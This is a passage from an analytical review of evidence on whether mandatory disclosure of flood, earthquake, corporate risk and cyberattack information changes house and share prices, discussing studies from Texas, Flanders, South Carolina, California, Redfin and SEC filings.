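If disclosure works by informing buyers, it should have little effect on the prices of houses whose flood risk they already knew. Rule changes in Texas and Flanders allowed researchers to test this.

Before 1 September 2019, Texas sellers had to disclose whether a house was in a 100-year flood zone or had flooded before. From that date, they also had to disclose whether it was in a 500-year flood zone, a floodway or a reservoir. The new form put all the flood questions in one section and required details of past claims and disaster aid. Buyers had to receive the form before making an offer.

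McClain and Mota, who work at the mortgage company Fannie Mae, studied about 2.2 million sales between 2017 and 2022. Prices in 500-year zones fell 4.2% relative to houses outside flood zones, a loss that E&E News put at roughly $15,000 per home. Prices did not change significantly in 100-year zones, where sellers had already been disclosing flood risk. Flood damage is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop, since it should have been worse in the riskier 100-year zones.

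The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the law lowered prices. The sharpest falls came around May 2021, 20 months after the law took effect. Buyers receive the disclosure form before making an offer, so the form itself would not explain such a delay. McClain and Mota think it more likely that something else was affecting risky properties at the time, and they discuss the pandemic and other sources of flood information as possible causes.

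The 4.2% fall is also larger than the benchmark implies. At the edge of a 500-year zone, where the yearly chance of a flood is 0.2%, an $80,000 loss costs $160 a year on average. That justifies a discount of $3,200, or 0.8% of a $400,000 house. Even if every flood destroyed the whole building, which makes up 71% of the value of an average American home, the discount would be only 2.8%. Buyers may have overreacted or thought the official maps understated the risk, or the pandemic may have caused part of the fall.

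In the postcodes hit by Hurricane Harvey, McClain and Mota could see which houses had flood insurance at the time and which had made a claim. Prices of houses in the 100-year zone with no identified claim rose after the new form came in. A seller who could report no claims after such a storm was giving buyers favourable information, so the average price in the zone may not have changed because some houses gained value while others lost it.

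Flanders, in Belgium, has required flood risk labels on property listings since 2013, so buyers can see the label before they visit. In *Housing market responses to mandatory flood risk disclosure*, Sun and Damen (2025) found that prices fell by up to 4.71% in "potential" flood zones, where the danger is less obvious. That figure is their largest estimate, not the average effect. They found no consistent change in "effective" flood zones, probably because buyers already knew about the risk. They used a difference-in-differences comparison and another confined to houses near the boundary.

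The Flemish and Texan results together support the idea that disclosure moves prices where it tells buyers something new.

### South Carolina, where valuations rose

South Carolina adopted a more detailed disclosure form in February 2023 and required it from June. Sellers already had to disclose the flood zone, and now also had to report whether the property had ever flooded, whether they had made flood repairs without an insurance claim, and whether they had received federal disaster aid.

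Doerner and colleagues examined 84,474 appraisals, the valuations that mortgage lenders order before approving a loan. They compared appraisals from 2022 to mid-2024 in areas with more than $250,000 of past NFIP claims with those in the rest of the state. Appraised values in the high-claim areas rose by 1.6% relative to the others.

Appraisers usually see the agreed price before they start, and in 89.2% of cases their valuation matched or exceeded it. They estimate a house's value by adjusting the prices of similar houses sold recently. After the new form was adopted, appraisers in the flooded areas chose slightly fewer comparison houses in flood zones, made smaller adjustments and used fewer negative words to describe the site. They appear to have been justifying prices that buyers and sellers had already agreed. *When risk does not discount* (2026), the version published in the journal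 Real Estate Economics, states the finding in terms of home prices, which also rose.

Experienced appraisers resisted more. Their valuations rose by 1.1%, compared with 2.4% for the others, and they became 2.3 percentage points more likely to value a house below the agreed price. The baseline for all appraisers was 12.2%. This gives some reason to doubt that professionals will use disclosures that amateurs ignore. A professional who is expected to approve a deal may have reason to play down the information, and knowing the local risks seems to counter this only partly.

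Timing is one likely reason more disclosure would raise prices. A South Carolina seller may deliver the form after receiving an offer, and Doerner and colleagues note that most buyers do not review disclosures until they are under contract. A form that reports no past flooding may also reassure buyers, even in an area where floods are common. If most houses in a flooded area have escaped damage so far, their price gains could outweigh the price losses of the few that have not.

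The form may also have had little to do with the rise. The flooded areas are mostly on the coast, where the average appraisal was $590,000, compared with $404,000 elsewhere. Demand for expensive coastal homes could have grown after the pandemic for unrelated reasons. Trends in appraised values looked parallel during 2022, but one year is a short period for checking this. Doerner and colleagues also could not see what individual sellers disclosed, so they could not test directly whether houses with no history of flooding gained value and flooded ones lost it.

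### How much flood risk is still missing from prices

Hino and Burke estimated how much of the flood risk on official maps was reflected in house prices. They compared sales of the same house before and after a new map placed it in the 100-year flood zone. Because each house was compared with itself, a fine view or a good school could distort the result only if its effect on the price changed at the same time.

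Across 5.65 million sales, a house lost an estimated 2.1% of its value when it entered a flood zone, with a 95% interval running from a fall of 4.9% to a rise of 0.8%. The benchmark for a full discount was 6.9%. Comparing different houses at the same moment, as many earlier studies had done, made houses in the flood zone appear to be worth 1.7% more. People like living near water, and the usual controls for location do not fully account for that preference.

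The discount was larger in states with strict disclosure laws. Houses added to a flood zone lost 4.1% of their value in states where sellers had to disclose the flood zone, past damage and insurance. Business buyers paid 6.9% less for such houses, equal to the full discount, while other buyers paid 1.8% less. Both comparisons fit the view that informed buyers pay less for risky houses.

Neither comparison proves that information caused the price differences. Hino and Burke applied each state's current disclosure rules to the whole period from 1996 to 2017, because past changes were hard to trace. States with strict rules may also differ from others in many ways. The interval around the 4.1% estimate runs from 0.7% to 7.3%, which includes the national average of 2.1%. The interval for business buyers runs from 1.7% to 11.7%, so their exact match with the benchmark is partly luck. The "business"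 category also includes family trusts and government agencies, and these buyers may have been better at bargaining as well as better informed.

Hino and Burke compared the actual price discount on homes in 100-year flood zones with the discount that would fully reflect flood risk. They calculated that the 3.8 million American homes in these zones were overvalued by $34 billion, an average of $8,950 each, according to Scientific American's *Homes in U.S. Flood Zones Are Vastly Overvalued*. The total was nearly $44 billion in the later journal version, according to SIEPR's *Research reveals homes in floodplains are overvalued by nearly $44 billion*.

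### Why the estimates cluster near 4%

| Place and year of the rule | Homes affected | Change in price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 1990s | 100-year zones | −4% | Pope |
| 27 US states, 1992–2003 | 100-year zones | −4% | Lee |
| Flanders, 2013 | "Potential" flood zones | Up to −4.71% | Sun and Damen |
| Flanders, 2013 | "Effective" flood zones | No consistent change | Sun and Damen |
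| Texas, 2019 | 500-year zones, newly covered | −4.2% | McClain and Mota |
| Texas, 2019 | 100-year zones, already covered | No significant change | McClain and Mota |
| South Carolina, 2023 | Areas with large past claims | +1.6% in appraised value | Doerner and colleagues |
| US states with strict rules | Homes newly mapped into 100-year zones | −4.1% | Hino and Burke |

The agreement between the negative estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Hino and Burke measured the whole discount for being in a flood zone, while the others measured the change after a disclosure law. The American samples also overlap. Louisiana, for example, is both one of Lee's states and one of the strict states. The 4% in the worked example at the start also depends on the numbers chosen, and a loss of $120,000 would have made it 6%.

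Houses in 100-year and 500-year flood zones lost about the same share of their value when disclosure began, even though a house at the edge of a 500-year zone has a fifth of the flood risk of one at the edge of a 100-year zone. If buyers were weighing probabilities, the losses would probably have differed more. A plausible explanation is that buyers react to the label. Most forms require a yes-or-no answer on whether a house is in a flood zone, and a "yes" may lower the price by about the same share whatever the probability of a flood.

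Publication bias could also push estimates towards 4%. Suppose the true fall is 2% and each study has a standard error of two percentage points. An estimated fall is then statistically significant only if it is at least 3.9%. About one study in six would find a fall that large by chance. If journals accepted only those studies, the average published estimate would be about 5%, more than twice the true fall.

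There is some evidence against such a strong filter on publication. The Texan and Flemish papers report zones where prices did not move, and the South Carolina study, which found the opposite result, appeared in a journal. Hollier (2023), in *Climate Change and Lemons in the Housing Market*, reported on other research in which mandatory disclosure raised home prices and loan sizes. In the wider research on flood zones, published estimates of the price effect range from a 75.5% loss to a 61% gain, so researchers can publish surprising results. But with so few disclosure laws to study, a formal test for publication bias could easily miss it. It seems safer to conclude that new information often lowers prices by a few per cent than to treat 4% as a constant.

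Prices may also fall because buyers subtract the cost of future insurance premiums from their offers. A buyer who learns that a house is in the 100-year flood zone may also learn that her lender will require a policy. If she expects to pay $800 a year for it and discounts at 5%, she will offer $16,000 less, even if she never thinks about floods. One study that Doerner and colleagues review found that prices fell by 3–5% after Congress cut premium subsidies in 2012. Comparing houses on either side of the zone's boundary cannot fully separate the effect of premiums from the effect of concern about floods, because the insurance requirement starts at that boundary.

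But premiums cannot explain the whole fall in prices. In Texas, prices fell in 500-year zones, where federal rules do not require insurance. Hino and Burke also found that the national discount stayed steady when Congress changed the subsidies in 2012 and 2014, although it should have changed if buyers cared only about premiums. In the 100-year zones, the fall probably reflects both fear of floods and the cost of insurance, but nobody has measured well how much each contributes.

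### Why a fall does not prove correct pricing

House prices can fall after a disclosure law and still be too high. In the strict states, the 4.1% discount is still 2.8 percentage points short of Hino and Burke's benchmark, which leaves a $400,000 house overpriced by $11,200. In the 500-year zones of Texas, prices may have fallen too far. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the discount before the law and the discount that the risk justifies, as well as how much prices fell.

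Estimates of how much flood-exposed American homes are overvalued differ widely. *Unpriced Climate Risk and the Potential Consequences of Overvaluation* (Gourevitch, Kousky and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at $121–237 billion, several times Hino and Burke's figure. Where the government subsidises insurance, even a house price that fully reflects the premium will understate the damage.

The average discount for flood risk can be correct even when the discounts on individual houses are wrong. On a simple form, a house just inside the boundary of a 100-year flood zone and one on the riverbank would both get a "yes". Suppose each is priced at $400,000 before any discount, and the first should sell for 2% less and the second for 6% less. If both sell for 4% less, the buyer of the riverbank house pays $8,000 too much and the seller of the other house receives $8,000 too little.

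## When do home buyers ignore hazard information?

Flood disclosure lowered house prices in several places, but an earlier Californian law about earthquake faults had little measurable effect. After an earthquake near Los Angeles in 1971, the legislature ordered the state geologist to map zones along active faults. From 1975, estate agents had to tell buyers if a house stood in one of these zones, which extended an eighth of a mile from a fault. Palm (1981), in *Public Response to Earthquake Hazard Information*, surveyed buyers and agents in Berkeley and central Contra Costa County, near San Francisco, to find out whether the warnings had any effect.

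### A warning that few buyers remembered

Palm's team telephoned 207 people who had bought a house in a fault zone within the past six months. Only 94 knew that their house was in one. People who had bought just outside the zones were about as likely to have heard of the zones, so the disclosures seem to have added little to what residents learned elsewhere.

The wording made the warning easy to miss. The legislature had changed the name of the areas from "geologic hazard zones" to "special studies zones". The standard contract addendum told buyers that "the property is or may be situated in a Special Studies Zone" and never mentioned earthquakes or faults. Nine of the 74 agents surveyed wrongly thought the term meant a flood zone or an area where officials planned transport surveys.

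Agents also tended to warn buyers late. The law did not say when they should disclose, and Palm (1980), in *Real Estate Agents and the Dissemination of Information on Natural Hazards*, found that 67 of the 74 agents disclosed when the buyer signed the purchase contract. Only seven mentioned the zone while showing the house.

But late disclosure cannot be the whole explanation. Among buyers who knew about the zones, roughly three-quarters remembered learning of them before choosing a house. Only three of them had tried to avoid the zones, and one had used the location to bargain. These counts could miss the strongest reactions, because the sample excluded anyone who learned of the fault and bought elsewhere. Palm therefore also interviewed buyers outside the zones. About 21% of them said earthquake zones had affected their choice of house, compared with 19% of buyers inside, so there was no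 sign that a large group had bought elsewhere to avoid the zones.

About half of the buyers who knew they lived in a zone thought their risk of loss was the same as elsewhere in the Bay Area. Their view was reasonable, since the zones marked where the ground might rupture and left out many areas prone to severe shaking. No zone ran through San Francisco, which an earthquake had devastated in 1906. Most informed buyers also expected the zone to have no effect on the price when they sold. Buyers who expect this have less reason to ask for a discount, even if the hazard worries them.

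Palm concluded that mandated disclosure "was doomed to failure" in these conditions, but her data do not show that informing buyers has no effect. Of the 87 buyers who knew they were in a zone, 14 had earthquake insurance, compared with 2 of the 90 who did not know. The informed buyers were also better educated, so knowing about the zone may not be why they bought insurance.

The price evidence was mixed too. Palm analysed more than 7,000 sales from 1972 and 1977. After the law, houses in the zones sold for about $4,200 less in central Contra Costa County, about the same in southern Alameda County and possibly more in Berkeley, where the fault runs through desirable hills. She attributed the differences to neighbourhood traits missing from her model. She also cites a study of Los Angeles County by Brookshire and Schulze, which found that the zones lowered prices by an average of $6,140.

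California replaced these varied methods with a standard form in 1998. Sellers and their agents must give buyers a "Natural Hazard Disclosure Statement" if the property lies in a mapped hazard area, as Ventura County's *Seismic Hazards & Earthquake Fault Zones* (2017) explains. The form covers floods, wildfires and earthquakes. Troy and Romm estimated that Californian homes in flood zones sold at a 4% discount after the form was introduced.

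The better form may not be the only reason buyers responded more to the flood warning than to the earthquake warning, because the hazards also differ. Buyers who receive the flood warning often have to buy insurance. Palm found that mortgage lenders took almost no account of the fault zones, so the earthquake warning had no immediate cost.

### Flood scores shown during the search

The best evidence on attention comes from an experiment that Redfin, an American estate agency with a large property website, ran voluntarily. Between October 2020 and January 2021, it randomly divided 17.5 million users into two groups. One group saw a flood score on every property page, from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme), and could open a chart of the chance of flooding over the next 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without the flood section. First Street, then a non-profit modelling organisation, supplied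 the scores. Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues (2024) analysed the results in *Expecting Climate Change*.

Redfin put the flood-risk scores about two-thirds of the way down the page, did not let users filter by them, and did not advertise them. On average, the scores had no significant effect on which homes people viewed. Most homes have a low flood risk, so most users had nothing to avoid.

People who had been viewing risky homes did start viewing less risky ones when they were shown the hazard information. Among registered users in this group, the average risk score of the homes they viewed fell by 4.7% relative to similar users without the information. The gap grew to nearly 12% by the ninth week, apparently because people gradually learned which places to avoid. Redfin reported that users who had been viewing homes with an average score of 9.5 switched to viewing homes averaging 8.5.

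Offers changed more than viewing did. Users who had started with high-risk homes made offers on homes with flood scores about 57% lower than those of the homes the comparison group chose. They were no less likely to make an offer, and they kept the same price range and number of bedrooms but accepted less walkable neighbourhoods. They took about 7% less time to make an offer. Redfin could track offers only for customers who used its own agents, a much smaller group than its website visitors, so the 57% figure is probably less precise than the viewing figures.

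Fairweather and her co-authors also studied the effect on prices, using chance differences in the share of each house's viewers who could see the scores. They estimated that a high-risk house sold for about $7,000, or 1.7%, less if all its Redfin viewers could see the scores than if none could. The experiment covered only about 8% of the housing market, so they divided 1.7% by 0.08 and suggested that informing everyone would lower the price by about 21%, or $85,000.

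That extrapolation deserves little weight. A sale price depends mainly on the highest bidders, so informing every buyer need not have 12 times the effect of informing one in 12. The paper calls the $85,000 plausible because the average federal flood insurance claim was $66,000, but a buyer does not expect that loss immediately or with certainty. At a discount rate of 5%, a $66,000 loss justifies an $85,000 discount only if the chance of a flood is about 6.4% every year. Fairweather, Redfin's chief economist, made the more modest claim at an event recorded by Brookings (2026) that it is hard to see climate risk in home values without looking at a very local level.

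Random assignment makes the basic finding credible, since the two groups should have differed only in what they saw. The subgroup results need more caution. Metcalfe (2024) entered the trial's design in a public registry, under the title *Expecting Climate Change*, more than three years after the experiment ended, so the entry cannot show which comparisons the team planned in advance. The authors did adjust their main estimates for testing several groups.

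### The price of the word "extreme"

After the trial, Redfin showed the scores to everyone, and other listing sites adopted them. *The price and distributional impact of flood risk disclosure* uses more than 25 million sales from 2016 to 2024 to estimate the effect on prices. On First Street's scale, a score of 8 is "severe" and a score of 9 is "extreme". Houses just either side of that cutoff have almost the same modelled risk, so a sudden gap in price there must come from the displayed score or its label. The study also subtracts any gap that existed before the sites published the scores.

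The gap was 3.3%, and houses labelled "extreme" took about a week longer to sell. The underlying risk hardly changes at the cutoff, so fully informed buyers would pay nearly the same for houses just either side of it. The gap is therefore good evidence that buyers respond to how a site presents a risk.

The effect varied widely by location. Coastal homes lost 11% at the cutoff, and those outside the official 100-year flood zones lost 16%, while inland homes barely changed. The inland result is hard to reconcile with the Redfin experiment, in which inland buyers sharply cut their offers on risky homes. The results may differ because the two studies make different comparisons. For example, a buyer who avoids every house with a score above 6 would change her offers, but would treat an 8 and a 9 alike.

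The discount also changed who bought the risky homes. On average, buyers just above the cutoff had 5.3% lower incomes and were 1.4 years older than buyers just below it. In the study's model, lower prices accounted for about 92% of this shift, and differences in how much people minded floods explained little. Poorer buyers may therefore have understood the warning but bought anyway because they couldn't afford safer houses.

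### Zillow and the dispute over accuracy

Zillow, the largest American listing site, adopted First Street's climate risk scores in September 2024 and began removing them from listings in November 2025. SEJ's *Zillow Removes Climate Risk Scores From Home Listings*, a digest of reporting by the New York Times, says the removal affected more than one million listings. Buyers can still follow a link to the scores on First Street's website.

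Estate agents had complained that Zillow's climate risk scores hurt sales. A Californian listing service that supplies Zillow with data also objected that it could not verify the scores, according to Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings* (2025). Shashoua's *First Street, advocates respond to Zillow removal of climate risk scores* reported that First Street's chief executive blamed the removal on a difficult property market rather than on his company's work. He also argued that hiding a score does not reduce the risk, so buyers would discover it after the purchase instead of before.

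Nebraska sued First Street in 2026, and Florida followed on 23 October. Both allege that the company presents speculative predictions as established facts. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *State of Nebraska v. First Street Technology, Inc*, the company's stated rule is not to change a score because of an individual dispute. One owner complained that their home scored 9 while adjacent homes on identical ground scored 1. WLRN's *Uthmeier* (2026) reported that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier wants First Street to tell users that its reports are uncertain and that other credible sources may contradict them. No court has yet ruled on either state's claims.

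The states stress that First Street finds high risk where the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which draws the official flood maps, finds little. This part of their case is weak, because a difference between the two sources does not by itself show which is wrong. FEMA's maps serve the federal insurance programme and leave out flooding from heavy rain, while First Street models rain and small streams and allows for future climate change. As a result, First Street identifies about 1.7 times as many properties with a 1% yearly chance of flooding.

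Disagreement between rival models is more troubling. Diario Las Américas' *Florida demanda a First Street sus puntajes engañosos de riesgo climático* describes a 2024 study of Los Angeles in which First Street's model and another agreed only 24% of the time on which properties were exposed. The researchers warned against relying heavily on such data to manage urban flooding, though they did not conclude that First Street's work lacked a scientific basis. A model can be useful for a whole city but wrong about many individual houses. If an error raises a $400,000 house's score from 8 to 9, the listing study's estimate implies a loss of about $13,000 for the owner, who has no effective way to correct the error.

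Zillow's sales figures are weak evidence for either side. Among homes listed in June 2024, 52% of those with high flood risk had sold by March 2025, compared with 71% of those with low risk. The Nebraska complaint cites this difference as proof of the scores' effect. But Zillow adopted the scores three months after those homes were listed, and homes in flood-prone areas can be hard to sell for other reasons, such as the cost of insurance.

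Redfin kept the scores, but both Redfin and Realtor.com now let sellers opt out or limit how the data appears, according to Business Report's *How climate risk scores are causing friction in the US housing market*. Buyers who reasoned like Grossman's apple buyers would assume the worst about a listing with no score, but they would first have to notice that the score was missing. First Street still licenses its data to lenders and insurers, so they may know a score that the buyer never sees.

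### Which conditions have been tested?

These cases suggest five conditions that could determine whether buyers act on hazard information: when they receive it, how prominent it is, how easily they can compare houses, whether they trust the source, and what they already believed. Researchers have isolated the effects of only a few of these conditions.

No study has isolated the effect of when buyers see hazard information. Redfin's users saw the scores while they were still choosing, and the agents in Palm's study mostly disclosed at the contract stage, but the two cases also differ in hazard, wording and decade. The Redfin experiment varied whether people saw a score, but not when they saw it. A site could isolate the effect of timing by showing some buyers the score on the listing and others the same score only after they make an offer.

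The listing study comes closest to isolating the effect of prominence, because the label changes at the cutoff while the risk hardly does. But the number changes along with the word, so the study cannot show which of them buyers noticed. The placement of a score may matter less than expected, since Redfin's users reacted to one well down the page. However, the score appeared on every property they opened, which gave them many chances to see it, so a legal form that a buyer reads once has to be clearer.

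The evidence on comparability is only suggestive. Redfin's scores had a large effect in postcodes where they varied widely from house to house and none where they were nearly uniform, as one would expect if buyers use scores to choose between similar homes. But the variation was not random, and postcodes with varied scores may differ in other ways, such as having more rivers. The agents in Palm's study gave buyers the impression that homes differed little in risk, because they could use their maps to show how many other houses were in the same zone.

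The role of trust is also untested. Palm suspected that buyers discounted warnings from agents who wanted to close the sale, but she did not compare agents with another source. People in Republican and Democratic counties responded similarly to Redfin's scores, so distrust of climate science does not seem to have blocked the effect. But the experiment took place before the public fight over the scores' accuracy, and buyers who have heard of the lawsuits might react differently. Showing the same score under FEMA's name to some buyers and under a private company's name to others would directly test whether the source matters.

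There is better evidence that buyers' responses depend on what they already believed about the risk. Redfin's scores most affected people looking at homes that First Street considered risky but FEMA did not, and people searching far from where they lived. In Texas and Flanders, too, prices fell mainly where the risk was new to buyers. Redfin randomly assigned who saw the scores, but not what people already believed, so other differences between these groups could explain the results.

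Hazard information can also fail to persuade the people who most need it. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes an experiment that gave First Street's information to homeowners who underestimated their flood risk, but changed neither their beliefs nor their decisions about buying flood insurance. Fairweather and her co-authors, who attribute the experiment to Conell-Price and Mulder, think owners resist bad news about a house they already have.

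A buyer can respond to a bad score by looking at another house, while an owner would have to accept that her house is worth less or pay for insurance every year. That would explain why similar information changed buyers' behaviour but not owners', although the experiments also differed in setting and in what they measured. Researchers could test the explanation by giving owners and prospective buyers the same scores for the same houses. If the explanation is right, a disclosure rule is more likely to change behaviour when it reaches people before they commit.

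## Do investors react to required risk warnings and incident reports?

Investors react to the risk warnings that American securities law requires listed companies to publish each year, but often months late. Since 2023, companies have also had to report serious cyberattacks. Cyberattacks seem to lower share prices slightly on average, but researchers disagree about whether the falls are distinguishable from chance. Investors can be expected to make better use of hazard information than house buyers do, because many of them read company filings for a living and they can sell within seconds of reading one.

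### What companies must warn about

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most listed companies to include risk factors in their annual reports since December 2005. Before that, companies generally had to include them only when they offered securities for sale. Smaller companies are exempt from the annual requirement. Companies don't have to state the probability of any risk or the size of the possible loss, so an investor can't calculate an expected loss from the risk factors alone.

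Companies have a legal reason to list as many risks as they can think of. A 1995 federal law makes it harder to sue a company over a forecast that proves wrong if the company published meaningful warnings with it. An extra warning takes little effort to write and may help in court. Long lists of risk factors could therefore become the kind of noisy disclosure that Grossman feared.

The SEC tried to shorten the lists of risk warnings in 2020. It told companies to discuss "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, to add a summary if the risk section exceeds 15 pages, and to put risks that apply to any business at the end.

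### Whether the warnings contain news

*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) counted words associated with five kinds of risk, including financial, legal and tax risk, in annual reports from 2005 to 2008, the first years of the requirement. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and they gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. This suggests that companies were not all copying the same warnings.

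Investors also seemed to learn from the disclosures. When a company disclosed more risk than its circumstances would predict, its abnormal return around the filing date tended to be lower, and its shares became more volatile. The gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell narrowed, which suggests traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed.

However, investors may have been reacting to the accounts or management's discussion of the year, which are published in the same annual report as the risk factors. Campbell and colleagues controlled for other characteristics of each company, but they could not test how investors would have reacted to the same report without its risk factors.

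Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, asked whether the wording of risk disclosures matters. They used software to search nearly 15,000 annual reports from 2006 to 2011 for names of people, places and organisations, and for dates, sums of money and percentages. They measured specificity by dividing the number of these items by the number of words in the risk-factor section. "We depend on a small number of customers" would score zero. "Acme accounts for 31% of our revenue, and its contract expires in March 2027" has three specific items in 14 words.

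Hope, Hu and Lu found that share prices moved more around the filing date when a company's risk factors were more specific. They measured only the size of the move, so the result does not show whether specific warnings raise or lower prices. A specific warning can reassure investors by showing that a problem is smaller than they feared. Analysts also judged a company's risk better when its warnings were specific.

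Companies choose how specific to be, so it is uncertain what causes the share price to move. A company with a large new lawsuit can report a court, a date and a sum of money, but its share price may move because of the lawsuit, regardless of how it words the warning. Still, the result is consistent with the flood studies, in which new information mattered most.

### Why some warnings took months to affect prices

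Most risk factors repeat last year's text, so a change in the wording can be informative, but a reader has to compare two long documents to find it. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) used software to score how similar each annual and quarterly report from US companies between 1995 and 2014 was to the same company's report a year earlier. They then followed the shares of companies that had changed their reports a lot and those that had barely changed them.

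Share prices hardly reacted when the altered reports came out, but over the following months the shares of companies that had changed their reports performed worse. An investor who bought shares in the companies with the fewest changes and bet against those with the most would have earned roughly 0.3% to 0.6% a month, after adjusting for the usual sources of return. Changes in the risk-factor section predicted the largest difference, up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year. The changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies, so they contained information about the business.

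This delayed fall is what one would expect if investors had overlooked the reports. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen also examined records of who downloaded the filings. Prices reacted sooner when more investors had downloaded both the new report and the old one, which suggests that most investors did not compare the two.

The 1.88% figure is the most favourable of many results, and it excludes trading costs. Such patterns also tend to weaken once investors know about them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, examined 97 published predictors of share returns and found that the predicted returns were 58% lower after publication. Investors now have cheap software for comparing documents, so they may miss fewer changes than they did before 2014. Even so, the study that produced the 1.88% figure is a strong reason to doubt that professionals will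 notice a warning merely because it is public.

The findings of Campbell and colleagues and of *Lazy Prices* are compatible if investors react to part of the information at once and the rest later. Investors can also price a risk they have known about for years while missing a recent change. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, scored companies by how closely their warnings about cyberattacks resembled those of companies that had been hacked. Shares of companies with high scores earned up to 8.3% a year more than others. A higher average return usually means that investors pay less for the same expected profits, so the difference suggests that they already took the risk of cyberattacks into account when pricing these shares.

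### The duty to report cyberattacks

Incident reports, unlike risk factors, describe events that have already happened. In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under a new Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), the report must include when the company discovered the incident, whether it is continuing, what data the attackers took or altered, and the likely effect on operations and finances. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must file an amendment later. It may delay the first report only if the US Attorney General asks in writing for a delay to protect national security or public safety.

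The company must file within four business days of judging the incident material, and it must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Suppose a company discovers an attack on 1 March, judges it material on 15 March and files on 19 March. The filing is on time, although customers or journalists may have known about the attack for more than two weeks. An event study centred on 19 March would miss any fall in the share price before then.

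Many companies filed early reports under Item 1.05 before deciding whether the incident was material. In January 2024, for example, Microsoft reported an attack that had not materially affected its operations, and said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to hurt its finances. Jenner & Block's *The SEC’s Approach to Cybersecurity Disclosure Decisions* attributes such filings to caution, because the SEC had been penalising companies that played down attacks.

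These filings made it harder for investors to recognise the serious cases. In May 2024, Erik Gerding, who then headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, asked companies to report other incidents under Item 8.01, the voluntary item for "other events". He warned that investors might otherwise mistake immaterial incidents for material ones, or material incidents for immaterial ones.

Companies seem to have followed this guidance. Of the 41 that reported a new cyber incident between April 2024 and February 2025, 26 used the voluntary item and 15 used Item 1.05, according to Greenberg Traurig. Filing under Item 1.05 now implies that management considers the attack material, so a company's choice of item is itself informative. But only six of the 15 described a material effect on their finances or results. None of the amendments Greenberg Traurig reviewed confirmed such an effect,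 and companies used most of them to announce that normal business had resumed.

### Three estimates of how far shares fall

Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 reports that 36 companies filed under the rule (Item 1.05) up to 12 November 2025. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the close on the day before the filing and the close five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%.

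Block used raw returns, without subtracting the movement of the market. Because the market usually rises slightly over six trading days, this should make the falls look a little too small on average. It also adds noise, and a few filings made just before a general fall in the market could distort the average of 54 filings.

The repeat filings are a bigger problem. Fifteen of the companies filed more than once and account for 33 of the 54 reports. Some of these 33 may be updates on attacks that investors already knew about. If the 54 reports contained only as much information as 36 independent ones, the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

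The comparison by size is also flawed, because Block sorted companies by their market value when he collected the data. A company whose shares had collapsed since the attack was therefore more likely to count as small. This could explain part of the difference between small and large companies, but to explain all of the difference, which is nearly eight percentage points, many companies would need to have fallen below the $2 billion cutoff.

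The average rise among larger companies does not show that their investors ignored the filings. If returns in that group varied as much as in the whole sample, an analysis of 29 filings could reliably detect an average fall only if it was about 5% or more. Large companies' shares usually fluctuate less, so the analysis could probably detect somewhat smaller falls, but it could still miss a fall of 1%.

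*The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) covers a much larger sample from before the rule, with 776 news reports of attacks on US-listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the report and −0.30% over three days, both significant at the 5% level by ordinary tests. Over 21 days it was −0.19%, which was indistinguishable from zero.

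Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali describe the one-day fall as an average loss of $309 million. They multiplied the average return, −0.15%, by the average company's market value, $206 billion, instead of averaging the companies' losses, which can mislead. Suppose that a company worth $400 billion loses nothing and one worth $12 billion loses 0.3%, or $36 million. The average loss is $18 million, but their method gives $309 million because the average return is −0.15% and the average value is $206 billion.

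The $309 million is probably too high, because smaller companies' shares seem to have fallen further. When a widely read outlet reported the attack, companies with below-median assets lost 0.79% over three days, compared with 0.06% for larger ones. A simple comparison of the two estimates suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This difference agrees with Block's result and does not depend on how he sorted companies.

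Surprise may matter as well as size. Companies reported as attacked for the first time lost 0.79% over three days, while those with earlier attacks lost 0.14%. This difference is only suggestive, because by a simple calculation it falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Companies with better data-protection scores also lost more than those with worse scores, perhaps because investors had trusted them.

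The third estimate looks far larger. In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues calculated that attacks from 2012 to 2022 reduced the combined value of the companies they studied by $277 billion. Their paper is the later version of the one in which Celeny and colleagues found an average abnormal return of −0.89%. They started with 106,248 news headlines and removed irrelevant stories, repeats and very small companies, which left 167 incidents at 73 companies.

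The $277 billion loss comes mostly from a few very large companies. The mean loss across the 167 incidents was about $1.7 billion, but the median was $123 million. The total also depends on an average fall that may be due to chance.

### How the corrections work

A t-value is an average divided by its standard error, a measure of how far the average would vary by chance. Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if its t-value is above about 1.96 or below about -1.96. If a researcher has underestimated the standard error, correcting it shrinks the t-value even if the average stays the same.

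Maréchal and colleagues correct for two reasons why this can happen: extra volatility around an attack, and correlation between the returns of different companies. Their procedure, slightly simplified, works as follows:

1. Divide each abnormal return by the normal daily fluctuation of that company's share. A 2% fall in a share that normally moves by 2% a day becomes −1.
2. Take the average of these scaled returns.
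3. Measure how widely the scaled returns vary across the incidents themselves, instead of assuming that they vary as they do on ordinary days.
4. Widen the standard error further to allow for the average correlation between companies.

With n companies, the resulting formula is

t = (A × √n) ÷ (s × √[1 + (n − 1) × r])

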